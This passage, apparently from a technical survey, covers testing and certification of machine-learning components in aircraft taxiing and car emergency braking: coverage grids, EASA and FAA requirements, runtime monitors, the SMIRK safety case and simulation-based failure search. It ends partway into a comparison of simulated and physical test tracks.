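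Stefani and colleagues write that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. I doubt this for encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart. In one of the ACAS Xu collisions that Bak and Tran found, the ownship was moving away from the intruder's path until the system turned it back. A grid that omits diverging encounters could never require a test for the same mistake in the vertical direction. Ignoring the previous advisory is also risky. ACAS Xu uses that advisory to help select which network to run, so a team that ignored it there could reach full coverage without running 36 of the 45 networks.

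### Factors that nobody listed

A grid can reveal gaps only in the parameters its authors thought of. In the small grid above, the nine clear, dry runs in the middle row might all have taken place before noon. The cell would be full, but none of its images would show the aircraft's shadow. The five clear afternoon runs would show the shadow, but only as it falls on this runway. On a runway that points in another direction, the shadow at the same hour would fall on a different part of the image.

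The grid accounts even less for tyre marks, because time, cloud and rain don't determine where they lie. A test set with only clean runways could fill all 15 cells. Fremont and colleagues initially included a tyre mark, with parameters for its position and appearance, but dropped it when experiments showed that its effect on TaxiNet was negligible. That result justifies leaving it out only for the network they tested, so a developer should repeat the experiment after retraining.

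Merging parameters can also hide a factor. Stefani and colleagues suggest replacing categories such as time of day with ranges of brightness, which a computer can divide into bins. For TaxiNet, this would have put a clear mid-morning and a clear mid-afternoon in the same bin because they are about equally bright, even though the shadow appears in the picture only in the afternoon. They do recommend checking that a merged parameter does not mask any difference in behaviour, for example by temporarily splitting it again.

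Adding every conceivable factor is also impractical, because ten more factors with two values each would turn 15 cells into 15,360. Testers have to choose, and the shadow experiment suggests doing so by looking for unexplained variation among runs in the same cell, finding what differs between the good and bad runs, and adding that factor to the list.

Covering every cell would not show that the network works. A cell counts as covered once a single scenario falls into it, regardless of how the network performs in that scenario, so Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient.

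### What aviation authorities ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach to learned components learning assurance. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network meets its requirements, copes with new data and tolerates disturbances. EASA set out the objectives in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper is not yet binding or definitive, but EASA can apply it in individual certification projects. One of the paper's worked examples is an automatic taxiing system studied with Boeing.

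EASA is developing formal rules. In November 2025, it responded to the EU's AI Act by publishing NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. A second proposal was to follow in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal. A third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems, was open for comment until 12 August 2026.

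Industry is writing its own standard, ED-324/ARP6983, through a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, gave a target publication date of June 2026, six months later than the date on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page. The provisions described here come from the 2025 draft, which the committee said could still change.

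EASA asks for data to be complete and representative. A test set is complete if it includes all the relevant conditions, and representative if they occur in the right proportions. These aims can conflict. A set with ten runs in every cell of the grid is complete, but contains far too many storms to be representative. One remedy is to weight the cells by how often they occur. One of EASA's suggested ways of showing compliance asks for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", but according to Stefani and colleagues it leaves open how complete the set must be. EASA has supported research on this question, and its *MLEAP final deliverable* treats completeness, representativeness and the handling of corner cases as a single task.

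For generalisation, meaning performance on data the network has not seen, EASA wants a bound with a number in it. A simple one comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. If a share f of n independent test runs fail, then with confidence 1 − δ the true failure rate is at most

f + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For the version of TaxiNet that failed 18% of about 4,000 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is 18% + 1.9%, or just under 20%. This bound holds only for new runs drawn in the same way, in the same simulator and on the same runway, so a bound for real airports would require a sample from them.

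Structural coverage has little place in this scheme because a single test case can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They work for two helicopter makers and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, and their paper compares the European approach with that of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

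The FAA works case by case. For example, it agreed with Collins on the evidence for a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, a first project deliberately chosen to be low-risk. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished network. The FAA expects evidence about the network itself, including its expected error, the confidence in that figure, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of the data. Results from TaxiNet partly support this concern. Four networks with the same training settings and amount of data had success rates ranging from 55% to 86% of runs, and only tests of the finished networks revealed the difference.

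Aviation assigns each function a design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. EASA, Europe's regulator, will not at first accept learned components at levels A or B, and the first issue of the draft standard ED-324 covers only level C and below. A safety assessment would have to decide the level for automatic taxiing, but it may well be A or B because the aircraft could run off a runway at speed.

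### DO-178C and the code that runs the network

The program that runs a trained network on an aircraft computer is ordinary software, so DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, applies to it unchanged. DO-178C requires tests for every requirement and a measurement of how much of the code those tests execute. Level C requires statement coverage, level B adds decision coverage (both outcomes of every decision), and level A adds MC/DC. Because the draft standard limits networks to level C, their code would need only statement coverage.

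This is the core of such a program, for one layer of ReLU neurons:

```
for i in range(n_out):
    total = bias[i]
    for j in range(n_in):
        total += weight[i][j] * x[j]
    if total < 0:
        total = 0
    y[i] = total
```

Running the program on one image will usually execute every line and both outcomes of the "if", because some neurons have negative sums and others positive ones. If the programmer had mistakenly written "n_in − 1" in the inner loop, the program would skip every neuron's last input, but coverage would still be 100%. A test that compares the program's outputs with those of the original trained network would find the mistake.

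EASA asks developers to compare the trained network with the version installed on the aircraft. They must document every step between the two and show that none degrades the network's behaviour. These steps usually include storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory. If this shifts TaxiNet's position estimate by up to 0.1 metres, the engineers have to subtract 0.1 metres from the error they allow the network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, testing the software and hardware separately cannot establish that the installed network matches the trained one, so the comparison has to take place after integration.

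Code coverage is more useful for the program around the network, because that program has branches that normal runs seldom enter. These branches might reject an image that is too old, restart a frozen camera, or pass a "no estimate" signal to the controller. If 4,000 successful taxi runs never included a frozen camera, a coverage report would show that the restart code had never run.

### Stopping the aircraft when the network fails

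A runtime monitor with a fallback controller can reduce how much must be shown about the safety of the learned component itself. The Simplex architecture, in which a simple controller is ready to replace a complex one, suits taxiing well because an aircraft on the ground can stop.

Suppose a monitor measures the aircraft's position without using the camera, for example by satellite navigation, and the fallback straightens the nose wheel and brakes. At 8 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the aircraft covers

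8 × 0.5 + 8² / (2 × 2) = 20 metres

before it stops. If it is heading 2 degrees away from the centreline, it drifts another 20 × sin 2° = 0.7 metres sideways. The monitor therefore has to act when the deviation reaches 0.8 metres, or the aircraft will end up more than 1.5 metres from the line. At 5 degrees the drift is 1.7 metres, and even an aircraft exactly on the line would stop too far away. The monitor has to check the heading as well as the position, and something must prevent the network from turning the aircraft sharply during the half-second delay.

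The proof of the 1.5-metre requirement depends on the monitor, the brakes and the drift calculation. If the monitor and brakes work and the calculation is correct, a wrong estimate from the network will not take the aircraft past the limit. Engineers can write the monitor and the fallback as conventional software, develop them to a higher assurance level than the network, and measure their test coverage with MC/DC where it applies.

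The network's tests now mainly have to show that it does not trigger the fallback too often. Measuring that rate requires a representative sample of taxi runs. The rate still matters for safety, because an aircraft that stops on an active runway obstructs the next one to land. At TaxiNet's best result, a 14% failure rate, the monitor would stop about one run in seven, and probably more, because it acts before the aircraft reaches the limit.

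The monitor makes more sense if it enforces a limit wider than 1.5 metres, because a position sensor accurate enough to enforce 1.5 metres could probably steer the aircraft by itself. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.5 metres, the monitor in the example has to act at a measured deviation of only 0.3 metres, which the aircraft may often reach when the system is working properly. On a runway 45 metres wide, a monitor whose sensor can be wrong by 3 metres could still keep the aircraft from running off the edge. The developer would then rely on the monitor to keep the aircraft on the runway, and on tests of the network to show that the aircraft stays within the 1.5-metre limit.

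The monitor must also not fail when the network does. If the network fails in 14% of runs and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of those failures, about 1.4 runs in 10,000 end in an undetected failure. But the same shadow might also cause errors in a monitor that looks for the runway edge in the same camera image, and the monitor would then miss far more than 1 in 1,000. A detector of unfamiliar images has the same weakness if it does not flag the shadow as unusual. Neither regulators nor the draft standard let a developer assume that a network is less critical just because it is part of a larger system. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA requires the full rigour of the level assigned to the network.

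The handover needs its own closed-loop tests. Fremont and colleagues' method would work with a different score. The search would vary the light, speed, heading and when the network fails, to find runs in which the aircraft exceeds the limit after the monitor has acted.

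## Pedestrian emergency braking, from hazard to test set

Boeing set a limit on how far the aircraft may stray when using TaxiNet, but the tests had no corresponding limit on the network's errors. In AMLAS, the University of York's method for building a safety case, developers derive such limits. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied the method to an emergency-braking system and published the whole safety case with its code and data.

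SMIRK brakes for pedestrians on country roads and runs only in a driving simulator. A radar detects objects ahead. When the car is less than four seconds from hitting one, a neural network (YOLOv5, a widely used object detector) checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks that the image resembles the training images, and a few hand-written rules check that the result is plausible. If both checks pass, the car brakes as hard as it can.

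### Two hazards and one requirement

The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. This can be fatal too, for example if the car behind hits the braking car, and the driver has almost no chance to prevent it. To address both hazards, the system requirement is that SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

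A car that braked for every object would never miss a pedestrian, but it would often brake unnecessarily. The balance between missed pedestrians and unnecessary braking depends on how confident the network must be before it reports a pedestrian. A lower confidence threshold would find more pedestrians but also produce more false detections. Borg and colleagues set the threshold at 0.448, aiming to keep false detections on the development data to 0.1% of images. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a system judged mainly on one measure can meet its acceptance criterion and still behave in unintended ways.

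### Limits for the detector

The team turned the system requirement into limits that it could check on images. They apply to objects that the car would reach in less than four seconds:

| Property | Limit |
|---|---|
| Pedestrians within 80 m | Detect at least 93% |
| Pedestrians within 50 m | Miss at most 7% |
| False detections within 80 m | At most 0.1% of images |
| Sequences of five images, within 80 m | In 99% of them, miss the pedestrian at most once |
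| Position of pedestrians within 80 m | Correct to within 50 cm |
| Processing speed | At least 10 images per second |

The detector must also work for pedestrians of any size, appearance or upright pose within 50 metres. The operational design domain is limited to a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

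Most of these requirements are adapted from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* (2020), a study of pedestrian crossings. The four-second limit comes from an earlier pedestrian detection system, and Borg and colleagues checked it against braking distances. The 93% comes from an illustrative example by Hawkins and colleagues. Borg and colleagues confirmed in trials that SMIRK could reach it, but this does not show that 93% is safe enough. Showing that would require starting from the risk to the pedestrian and calculating how many images the detector can be allowed to miss.

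### What a higher speed would change

Such a calculation is possible for missed images. At speed v, the car is 4v metres from a stationary pedestrian when the four seconds begin. With braking deceleration a, it needs v²/2a metres to stop. The time left for detection is therefore

4 − v/2a seconds.

The camera delivers ten images per second. Suppose that the brakes achieve 8 metres per second squared on a dry road and 4 on a wet one, and that they respond immediately:

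| Speed and road | Distance at four seconds | Braking distance | Images before it is too late to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 km/h, dry | 78 m | 24 m | 27 |
| 70 km/h, wet | 78 m | 47 m | 15 |
| 90 km/h, dry | 100 m | 39 m | 24 |
| 90 km/h, wet | 100 m | 78 m | 8 |

If one detection is enough to trigger the brakes, the last column gives a limit on consecutive misses. If the detector loses a pedestrian for a full second, the car would still stop in time in the first three cases but not in the fourth, even though the average detection rate could be the same in all four.

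The test set would also need images of wet roads with reflections and spray. At 90 km/h, the detector has to work at 100 metres instead of 80, and SMIRK's data already include pedestrians at this distance. Beyond 80 metres, the system found children in only 76% of images. It would still have passed the 93% limit, because it scored 93.7% over all distances and all pedestrians by the measure that Borg and colleagues used. To catch this weakness, the team would have to apply the limit separately to each distance band and each group of pedestrians.

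### Data requirements and slices

The next step in AMLAS is to specify the data. Hawkins and colleagues ask for data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements under these headings. To be complete, for example, the data must include pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, at every pace up to 15 km/h and from every angle. To be accurate, the box marking a pedestrian must contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension.

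A script then generated the images. For pedestrians crossing the road, it combined two starting sides, four walking speeds, seven crossing angles and ten starting distances into 560 scenarios. It added 56 in which the pedestrian moves along the road, and ran all 616 with each of eight human figures. Another 100 scenarios used simple shapes (spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders) to represent objects that should not trigger the brakes.

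No pedestrian figure appears in more than one of the three datasets. The developers trained the detector on two men and a woman, and tested it themselves on a different man and woman. Engineers from another company then did the final verification with a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. This is a stricter test than splitting the images at random, because the detector has to recognise people who were not in its training data.

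The mix of pedestrian figures roughly follows fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden, but includes more women to reduce possible bias. Children make up 12.5% of the figures, close to their 12% share of those deaths but well below their 23% share of the population. Because the mix gives more weight to groups that die more often in these accidents, the results do not estimate how often SMIRK would fail in ordinary driving.

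To find weaknesses that an average would hide, the team also reported results for slices of the data: near and far pedestrians, walkers and runners, men, women, children, and people partly outside the image.

### Results against the limits

These are the results on the verification data, with and without the network that rejects unfamiliar images:

| Property | Limit | Detector alone | With rejection |
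|---|---|---|---|
| Detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 cm, and the slowest image in the system tests took 52 milliseconds to process, so SMIRK met the other two limits easily.

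Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete system meets every requirement, but it exceeds the limit in the last row. The written requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, and the system had them in 2.3%. The results table gives the limit as 3%, and Borg and colleagues do not explain the difference.

For the first row, the team used an unusual definition, dividing the number of detections by all images, including those without a pedestrian. This made SMIRK look worse than it was, since the complete system found the pedestrian in 98% of the images that contained one within 80 metres. A similar choice made false detections look much rarer than they were. In the developers' own test, the detector alone mistook a cone or a sphere for a person about 430 times within 80 metres, which is about 0.4% of all 105,588 images. But only about 4,100 of those images had no pedestrian,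 so the detector was wrong in roughly one in ten of them. A test set with more cones and fewer people would have given the same detector a much higher false-detection rate.

SMIRK can examine 40 images during a four-second approach to an object. If errors were independent, even a false detection rate of 0.1% per image would produce at least one false detection in about 4% of approaches.

The slice with people partly outside the image is also well over the limit for missed pedestrians. The complete system missed 22% of these people, and the detector alone missed 16%. These images make up only about 0.5% of the images with pedestrians, so they hardly affect the average. Borg and colleagues recorded this as a known weakness. A miss may do little harm if the person is fully visible a moment later, but there may be no time for that when a pedestrian steps out close to the car.

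### Rejecting unfamiliar images

The second network is an out-of-distribution detector, a runtime monitor that flags inputs unlike the training data. SMIRK uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It learns to do this well for images like those it was trained on, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests that the input is unfamiliar. SMIRK rejects a detection if the mean squared difference exceeds 0.004.

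At first, the team gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. It could detect nightfall or heavy fog, but not a cone on the road, because the background dominated the result. The team then gave it only the part of the image that the detector had marked as a pedestrian. At close range the autoencoder still could not reliably tell cylinders from people, so SMIRK switches it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

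The monitor rejected every cone, sphere, cube and pyramid that the detector had mistaken for a person, which brought the false detections below the limit. These four plain shapes had been kept out of training, but they are a small sample of what can appear on a road. The tests included no deer, rubbish bins or road signs, and no people in wheelchairs, whom the monitor should accept.

The cost is that it also rejects real pedestrians. In the developers' own test within 80 metres, it removed 431 false detections and lost only 20 correct ones. In the final verification, it removed 307 false detections but lost 2,762 correct ones. Nearly all of these losses involved one figure:

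| Figure (about 67,600 images each) | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

Most of the misses for the child were beyond 80 metres, outside SMIRK's operating range, but this was not true for the construction worker. All the detections lost because of the monitor were within 50 metres, where each figure appears in about 29,000 images. The complete system therefore missed the worker in about 9% of these images, above the required limit of 7%. Borg and colleagues looked closely at children, whom they considered the hardest group, and found that SMIRK met the limits for them, but they did not examine the results for the worker in the same way.

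The autoencoder probably treated a man dressed for construction work as unfamiliar because the developers had trained it on images of people in casual and business clothes. They had trained the main detector on the same images, but it still detected him almost every time.

These losses matter more than the percentages suggest, because SMIRK never brakes for an object after the monitor has rejected it. If the monitor rejects the worker once at 40 metres, SMIRK will not brake for him at 20 metres either, and the driver has to. The team should therefore have counted the encounters in which the monitor rejected the worker at least once, as well as the rejected images. If those images are spread over many of his 616 scenarios, far more than 9% of the encounters could end without automatic braking.

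SMIRK's only fallback is the driver, and the hazard analysis assumes an attentive one. In a driverless car, the same monitor would have to respond differently to an unfamiliar object, for example by slowing the car gently until a second sensor can identify the object.

### Braking tests in the simulator

For the system tests, the team varied the pedestrian's identity, starting position, distance, speed and direction, as well as the car's speed. Dividing each parameter into a few ranges gave 2,430 combinations. The team selected 25 that together cover every pair of ranges from different parameters, and added 13 scenarios with shapes. It then repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical values.

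SMIRK braked in all the pedestrian scenarios and in none of those with shapes. The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the first 25. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and SMIRK slowed the car from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car's speed fell only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second.

Both runs passed because the test required SMIRK only to start braking, not to avoid the collision. That can be reasonable when a collision is unavoidable, but in the second case there was about one second before impact, and even moderate braking would have reduced the speed by several metres per second. According to the results, SMIRK braked without delay, but the delay is measured from when the radar first reports an imminent collision, so it would not include any lateness in that report. A better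 test would also limit the impact speed, based on how much the brakes could slow the car from the moment the pedestrian appears.

The system tests were also unlikely to reveal the problem with the construction worker. He appears in four of the 25 scenarios, or eight runs when the random versions are included. If the monitor caused SMIRK to ignore him in 5% of encounters, the chance that all eight runs would pass is 0.95⁸, or 66%.

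Meeting the component limits does not guarantee that the system meets its requirement. Component tests can also be too strict. They count a detection as false if the predicted box overlaps too little with the true one, even when it contains a pedestrian and braking would be right. Many of the remaining false detections were of this kind. Engineers therefore need to check that each component limit matters for braking. They could, for example, replay the component's recorded errors in the braking simulation.

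### An empty road in a simulator

Every image in SMIRK's data comes from the simulator, which Borg and colleagues consider a particular problem for negative examples, which the detector should ignore. A camera on a real road records signs, shadows, animals and litter without anyone planning it, but objects appear in the simulator only if somebody scripts them. The background also hardly changes apart from drifting clouds, so the false-detection rate is measured on nearly empty scenes.

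The radar model is simple too, with one signature for all pedestrians and another for all shapes. The radar determines when the camera network runs, so more realistic signatures could have changed the system test results, as Borg and colleagues acknowledge. The car was also stationary in all the images used to train and test the networks, although the system tests used a moving car.

The narrow operating domain is a different kind of limitation. Borg and colleagues chose it so that they could finish a complete safety case, and even this one needed 34 separate documents and other pieces of evidence. A case that is valid in this domain is little evidence of safety in ordinary driving. The domain has no parked cars, for instance, so a child can never run out from behind one. Its pedestrians also never change speed, so the four-second calculation is always right. A real pedestrian may stop at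 the kerb, and braking for that person would be ghost braking. A team that added parked cars or pedestrians who change speed would have to return to the hazard analysis, because new images alone would not establish when SMIRK should brake.

### ISO/PAS 8800

SMIRK's developers followed ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough, for example because the system cannot recognise a pedestrian. ISO later published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) in December 2024, which applies to safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

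The document addresses unsafe behaviour of the whole vehicle, including behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs. It describes properties that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains, but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. A draft from August 2024 has sections on data, deriving safety requirements, and choosing metrics and thresholds. The document thus covers the same steps as AMLAS, but because it applies to all kinds of AI in cars, it cannot specify whether a pedestrian detector needs 93% or 99%, or which images to count.

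### Choosing tests for the defects they reveal

SMIRK's test data came from a list of parameters. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, propose selecting data for the defects that they are likely to reveal. Their paper appeared in the journal of the Safety-Critical Systems Club. A good test, in this approach, is one that has the potential to expose a fault. The tester works in four steps:

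1. Choose a measure of data quality, and identify the kind of defect it can reveal. Coverage of weather conditions, for example, can reveal a failure in weather that nobody tested.
2. Measure the existing test set. If it falls short of the target, add new data.
3. Run the component on the new data. If its performance drops, the data have exposed a weakness and are worth keeping.
4. Repeat with another measure, to find other kinds of defect.

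Sahu and Carlan tried this on two small examples. A network that recognises stop signs missed 3.3% of them on the original test set and 32.6% with artificial snow added. A second network marks railway track in images. Its test set already contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels (99.7% coverage), but the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so the coverage score did not reflect the lack of fog. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog, the overlap between the predicted and true areas fell from 57.7% to 43.9%.

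However, a drop in performance does not by itself show that a test is useful, because almost any classifier will fail if the images become strange enough. When Sahu and Carlan also altered images of stop signs to produce patterns of neuron activity that the test set lacked, the network missed 98.3% of the signs. They accept that testers must check whether artificial inputs could occur in the operating domain, and they would add a runtime monitor for cases that the tests do not cover. In their experiment, a monitor reduced the share of missed signs in snow from 32.6% to 7.9%, but only among the images it let through. As with SMIRK, the benefit is impossible to judge without knowing how many real signs the monitor rejected.

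For SMIRK, the team would look for pedestrians whom the monitor wrongly rejects. It could add figures with helmets, long coats, umbrellas and pushchairs, and run each one that the monitor rejects through the full braking scenarios. After retraining the autoencoder, the team would need new figures for the final verification, because the construction worker would already be part of the development data.

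## Searching for failures in simulated driving

SMIRK's developers chose all 38 of their basic braking scenarios before running any. A search instead uses the result of each simulation to choose the next, so it can find conditions that nobody thought to list. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) combined a list of scenarios with a search to test a simulated car in a closed loop.

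The simulator draws the view from the car's front camera, and a neural network called SqueezeDet marks the cars and pedestrians in it. A hand-written controller estimates where these objects are heading and brakes or steers away if it predicts a collision. The simulator then moves the car and draws the next image.

### Scoring how close a run came to failure

A search needs a requirement that a computer can score. Tuncali and colleagues write theirs in signal temporal logic (STL), a form of temporal logic for measured values such as distance and speed. "Always keep more than 2 metres from the car ahead" becomes

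□ (d > 2)

where d is the distance and □ means "at every moment". The symbol ◇ means "at some moment", and both can carry a time limit, as in "within one second".

As in the TaxiNet tests, the robustness of a run is the margin by which it meets the rule. For this rule,

robustness = (smallest value of d during the run) − 2.

If the distance drops to 1.2 metres, the robustness is −0.8, and the run has broken the rule although the cars never touched.

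When a rule joins two conditions with "and", its robustness is the smaller of the two margins. This can mislead a search if the units differ. Suppose a rule requires a gap above 2 metres and a speed below 20 metres per second, and a run has margins of 5 metres and 0.5 metres per second. The robustness is 0.5, so the search will focus on the speed, even if the gap is the greater danger. Engineers can avoid this by rescaling the margins.

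To break the rule, an optimiser changes the scenario and keeps changes that lower the robustness. Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle and detects it at 40 metres. The brakes respond half a second later and slow the car by 8 metres per second squared. At speed v, the car stops 40 − 0.5v − v²/16 metres short of the vehicle. A search over the speed might go like this:

| Simulation | Speed | Smallest distance | Robustness | What the optimiser does |
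|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 m/s | 16 m | 14 | Starts here |
| 2 | 20 m/s | 5 m | 3 | Keeps the change |
| 3 | 18 m/s | 10.75 m | 8.75 | Usually goes back to 20 m/s |
| 4 | 21 m/s | 1.94 m | −0.06 | Reports a violation |

Tuncali and colleagues use simulated annealing, an optimiser that accepts a worse (higher) score often at the start of a search and rarely towards the end. Otherwise it could get stuck where every small change raises the score, even though a larger change would break the rule. A search would be unnecessary with one parameter and a formula, but no formula gives the distance at which a network will recognise a white van in fog, so testers have to simulate it.

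At 22 metres per second, the car in the example would hit the vehicle at about 4.5 metres per second, and at 30 the impact speed would be about 22. The smallest distance is zero in both runs, so both score −2 and the search cannot rank one above the other. Tuncali and colleagues were most interested in near misses and very slow collisions, which they call glancing cases, because these lie on the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. They designed their score to be far below zero for hard collisions, and searched for the run with the score closest to zero.

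### Nine tests for 81 combinations

An optimiser can change a car's speed gradually, but not its type, such as van or hatchback. For such choices, Tuncali and colleagues used covering arrays, which are short lists of tests that include every combination of values for any two factors, or for any three or more in stricter versions.

Four factors with three values each have 3⁴ = 81 combinations. These nine tests cover every pair:

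| Test | Parked car | Car colour | Pedestrian's clothes | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hatchback | White | White | Clear |
| 2 | Hatchback | Blue | Blue | Rain |
| 3 | Hatchback | Red | Black | Fog |
| 4 | Van | White | Blue | Fog |
| 5 | Van | Blue | Black | Clear |
| 6 | Van | Red | White | Rain |
| 7 | Lorry | White | Black | Rain |
| 8 | Lorry | Blue | White | Fog |
| 9 | Lorry | Red | Blue | Clear |

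The four factors form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, for a total of 54. Each test covers six of these combinations, so covering all 54 requires at least nine tests.

The list covers only 36 of the 108 combinations of three values. For example, no test has a white car, white clothes and fog, which could well be the hardest case for a camera. In their longer follow-up paper, *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) show a failure that depends on three factors. When they changed a car and a pedestrian's trousers from blue to white, the network missed the car. With a different model of car in the same white, it found the car but missed the pedestrian.

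In some studies of ordinary software, testing combinations of two to four inputs was enough to find more than 90% of failures. A neural network, however, may be sensitive to larger combinations.

### Searching from the most promising tests

In the 2018 experiment, the test car drives along a street with parked cars on both sides. A pedestrian steps out between two of them, crosses in front of the test car, and turns back. Thirteen discrete factors set the models and colours of five cars, the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers, and whether there is fog. Three continuous factors set the pedestrian's speed and the starting positions of the test car and one other car.

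With the continuous factors divided into four steps each, there are more than 31 billion combinations. A covering array of 47 tests includes all 2,562 pairs. Tuncali and colleagues compared three strategies, each with 20 trials of 200 simulations:

| Strategy | How it used the 200 simulations | Average distance from the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 200 random scenarios | Largest |
| Array, then random | 47 array tests, then random continuous values around the best of them | Smaller |
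| Array, then annealing | 47 array tests, then simulated annealing over the continuous values | Smallest |

The last two strategies kept the discrete choices from the array test with the score closest to zero. They moved on to the next-best test after at most 50 simulations. In one array test, the network failed to detect a white car ahead, but the test car steered round it. The annealing search kept the colours and models, changed the positions and speeds, and found a run in which the same detection failure led to a rear-end collision.

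This comparison measures how close each strategy gets to the boundary, not how many failures it finds or how varied they are. Tuncali and colleagues chose this measure because the simple controller and the nature of the scenario made ordinary collisions easy to find.

The 2019 paper does count failures. In its main scenario, a pedestrian again walks out between parked cars, and the team varied the speeds, the test car's position in its lane, the model of the parked car next to the pedestrian, and the colours of that car and the pedestrian's clothes. They ran 195 array tests, and then up to 300 more simulations for each of three rules, starting from the passing tests with the smallest margins:

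| Rule | Broken in the array tests | Further violations from the search |
|---|---|---|
| The car never hits an object | 67 | 5 |
| The sensor detects a visible object within a set time | 65 | 8 |
| No collision follows shortly after a spell of poor detection | 67 | 12 |

The vehicle broke each rule in about a third of the array tests, while the search found at most one new violation per 25 simulations. The search had the harder task because the array tests had already found the easy failures. The experiment did not include a random strategy, so 195 random scenarios might have produced violations as often as the array tests did.

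A search is more useful where failures are rarer or harder to describe. In another scenario, a car that also had radar and lidar turned left at a junction while an oncoming car ran a red light. After 58 simulations, the search found a run in which the turning car estimated the other car's position incorrectly, predicted no collision, and braked too late.

A third scenario tested a comfort rule that forbids releasing the brakes three times in quick succession. After 232 simulations, the search found a violation, with releases at 5.46, 5.60 and 5.85 seconds, when no collision was likely. A tester watching the video might easily miss this, but checking the formula detects it automatically.

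### Steering errors in a recording and in the lane

Closed-loop simulation is slow, so developers would save time if component tests could predict its results. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of test in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, using three public networks that turn camera images into steering angles: Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda. The component test, which they call offline testing, measures the average error in the steering angle over a fixed sequence of images. In the closed-loop test, the network steers a simulated car, and the score is the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane. A distance of 1.5 metres or more counts as leaving the lane.

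Before comparing them, the team checked whether simulated images were a fair substitute for real ones. They generated 100 simulated drives and found stretches of a real recording with similar steering for 92 of them. Each network's average error on the simulated and real images was then compared. The difference was less than 2.5 degrees in about 96% of the pairs for Autumn and 97% for Komanda, but only 66% for Chauffeur.

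The main comparison used simulated images for both kinds of test, so a difference in image quality could not explain the results. Whenever the component test found large errors, the closed-loop test found serious lane departures. The closed-loop test also found many lane departures in scenarios where the component test had found only small errors.

Small errors can add up when the car acts on them. On the real recordings, the three networks were wrong by about 0.9 to 1.4 degrees on average. A network that errs by 1 degree, alternating between left and right, has the same average error as one that always errs by 1 degree to the left. The first keeps the car close to its line, but the second takes a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase 1.5 metres off its line after about 21 metres if nothing corrects it.

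Ul Haq and colleagues then looked for conditions, such as certain roads or weather, in which the two tests agree, so that developers could skip the closed-loop test there. In more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, they found no condition in which the probability of agreement was above 71%. Even under the best condition, skipping the closed-loop test would risk a wrong answer in more than a quarter of cases.

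A component test is still useful for rejecting a bad network early, because in this study every large error led to a serious failure. The network alone did the steering here, so that result may not hold for a car with other sensors that can catch the error.

### A simulated track and a physical one

A closed-loop simulation can also give different results from a physical car. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a one-sixteenth-scale electric car on an 11-metre track with a simulation of both. They matched the camera, speed, steering range and road markings, and tested three designs of steering network.

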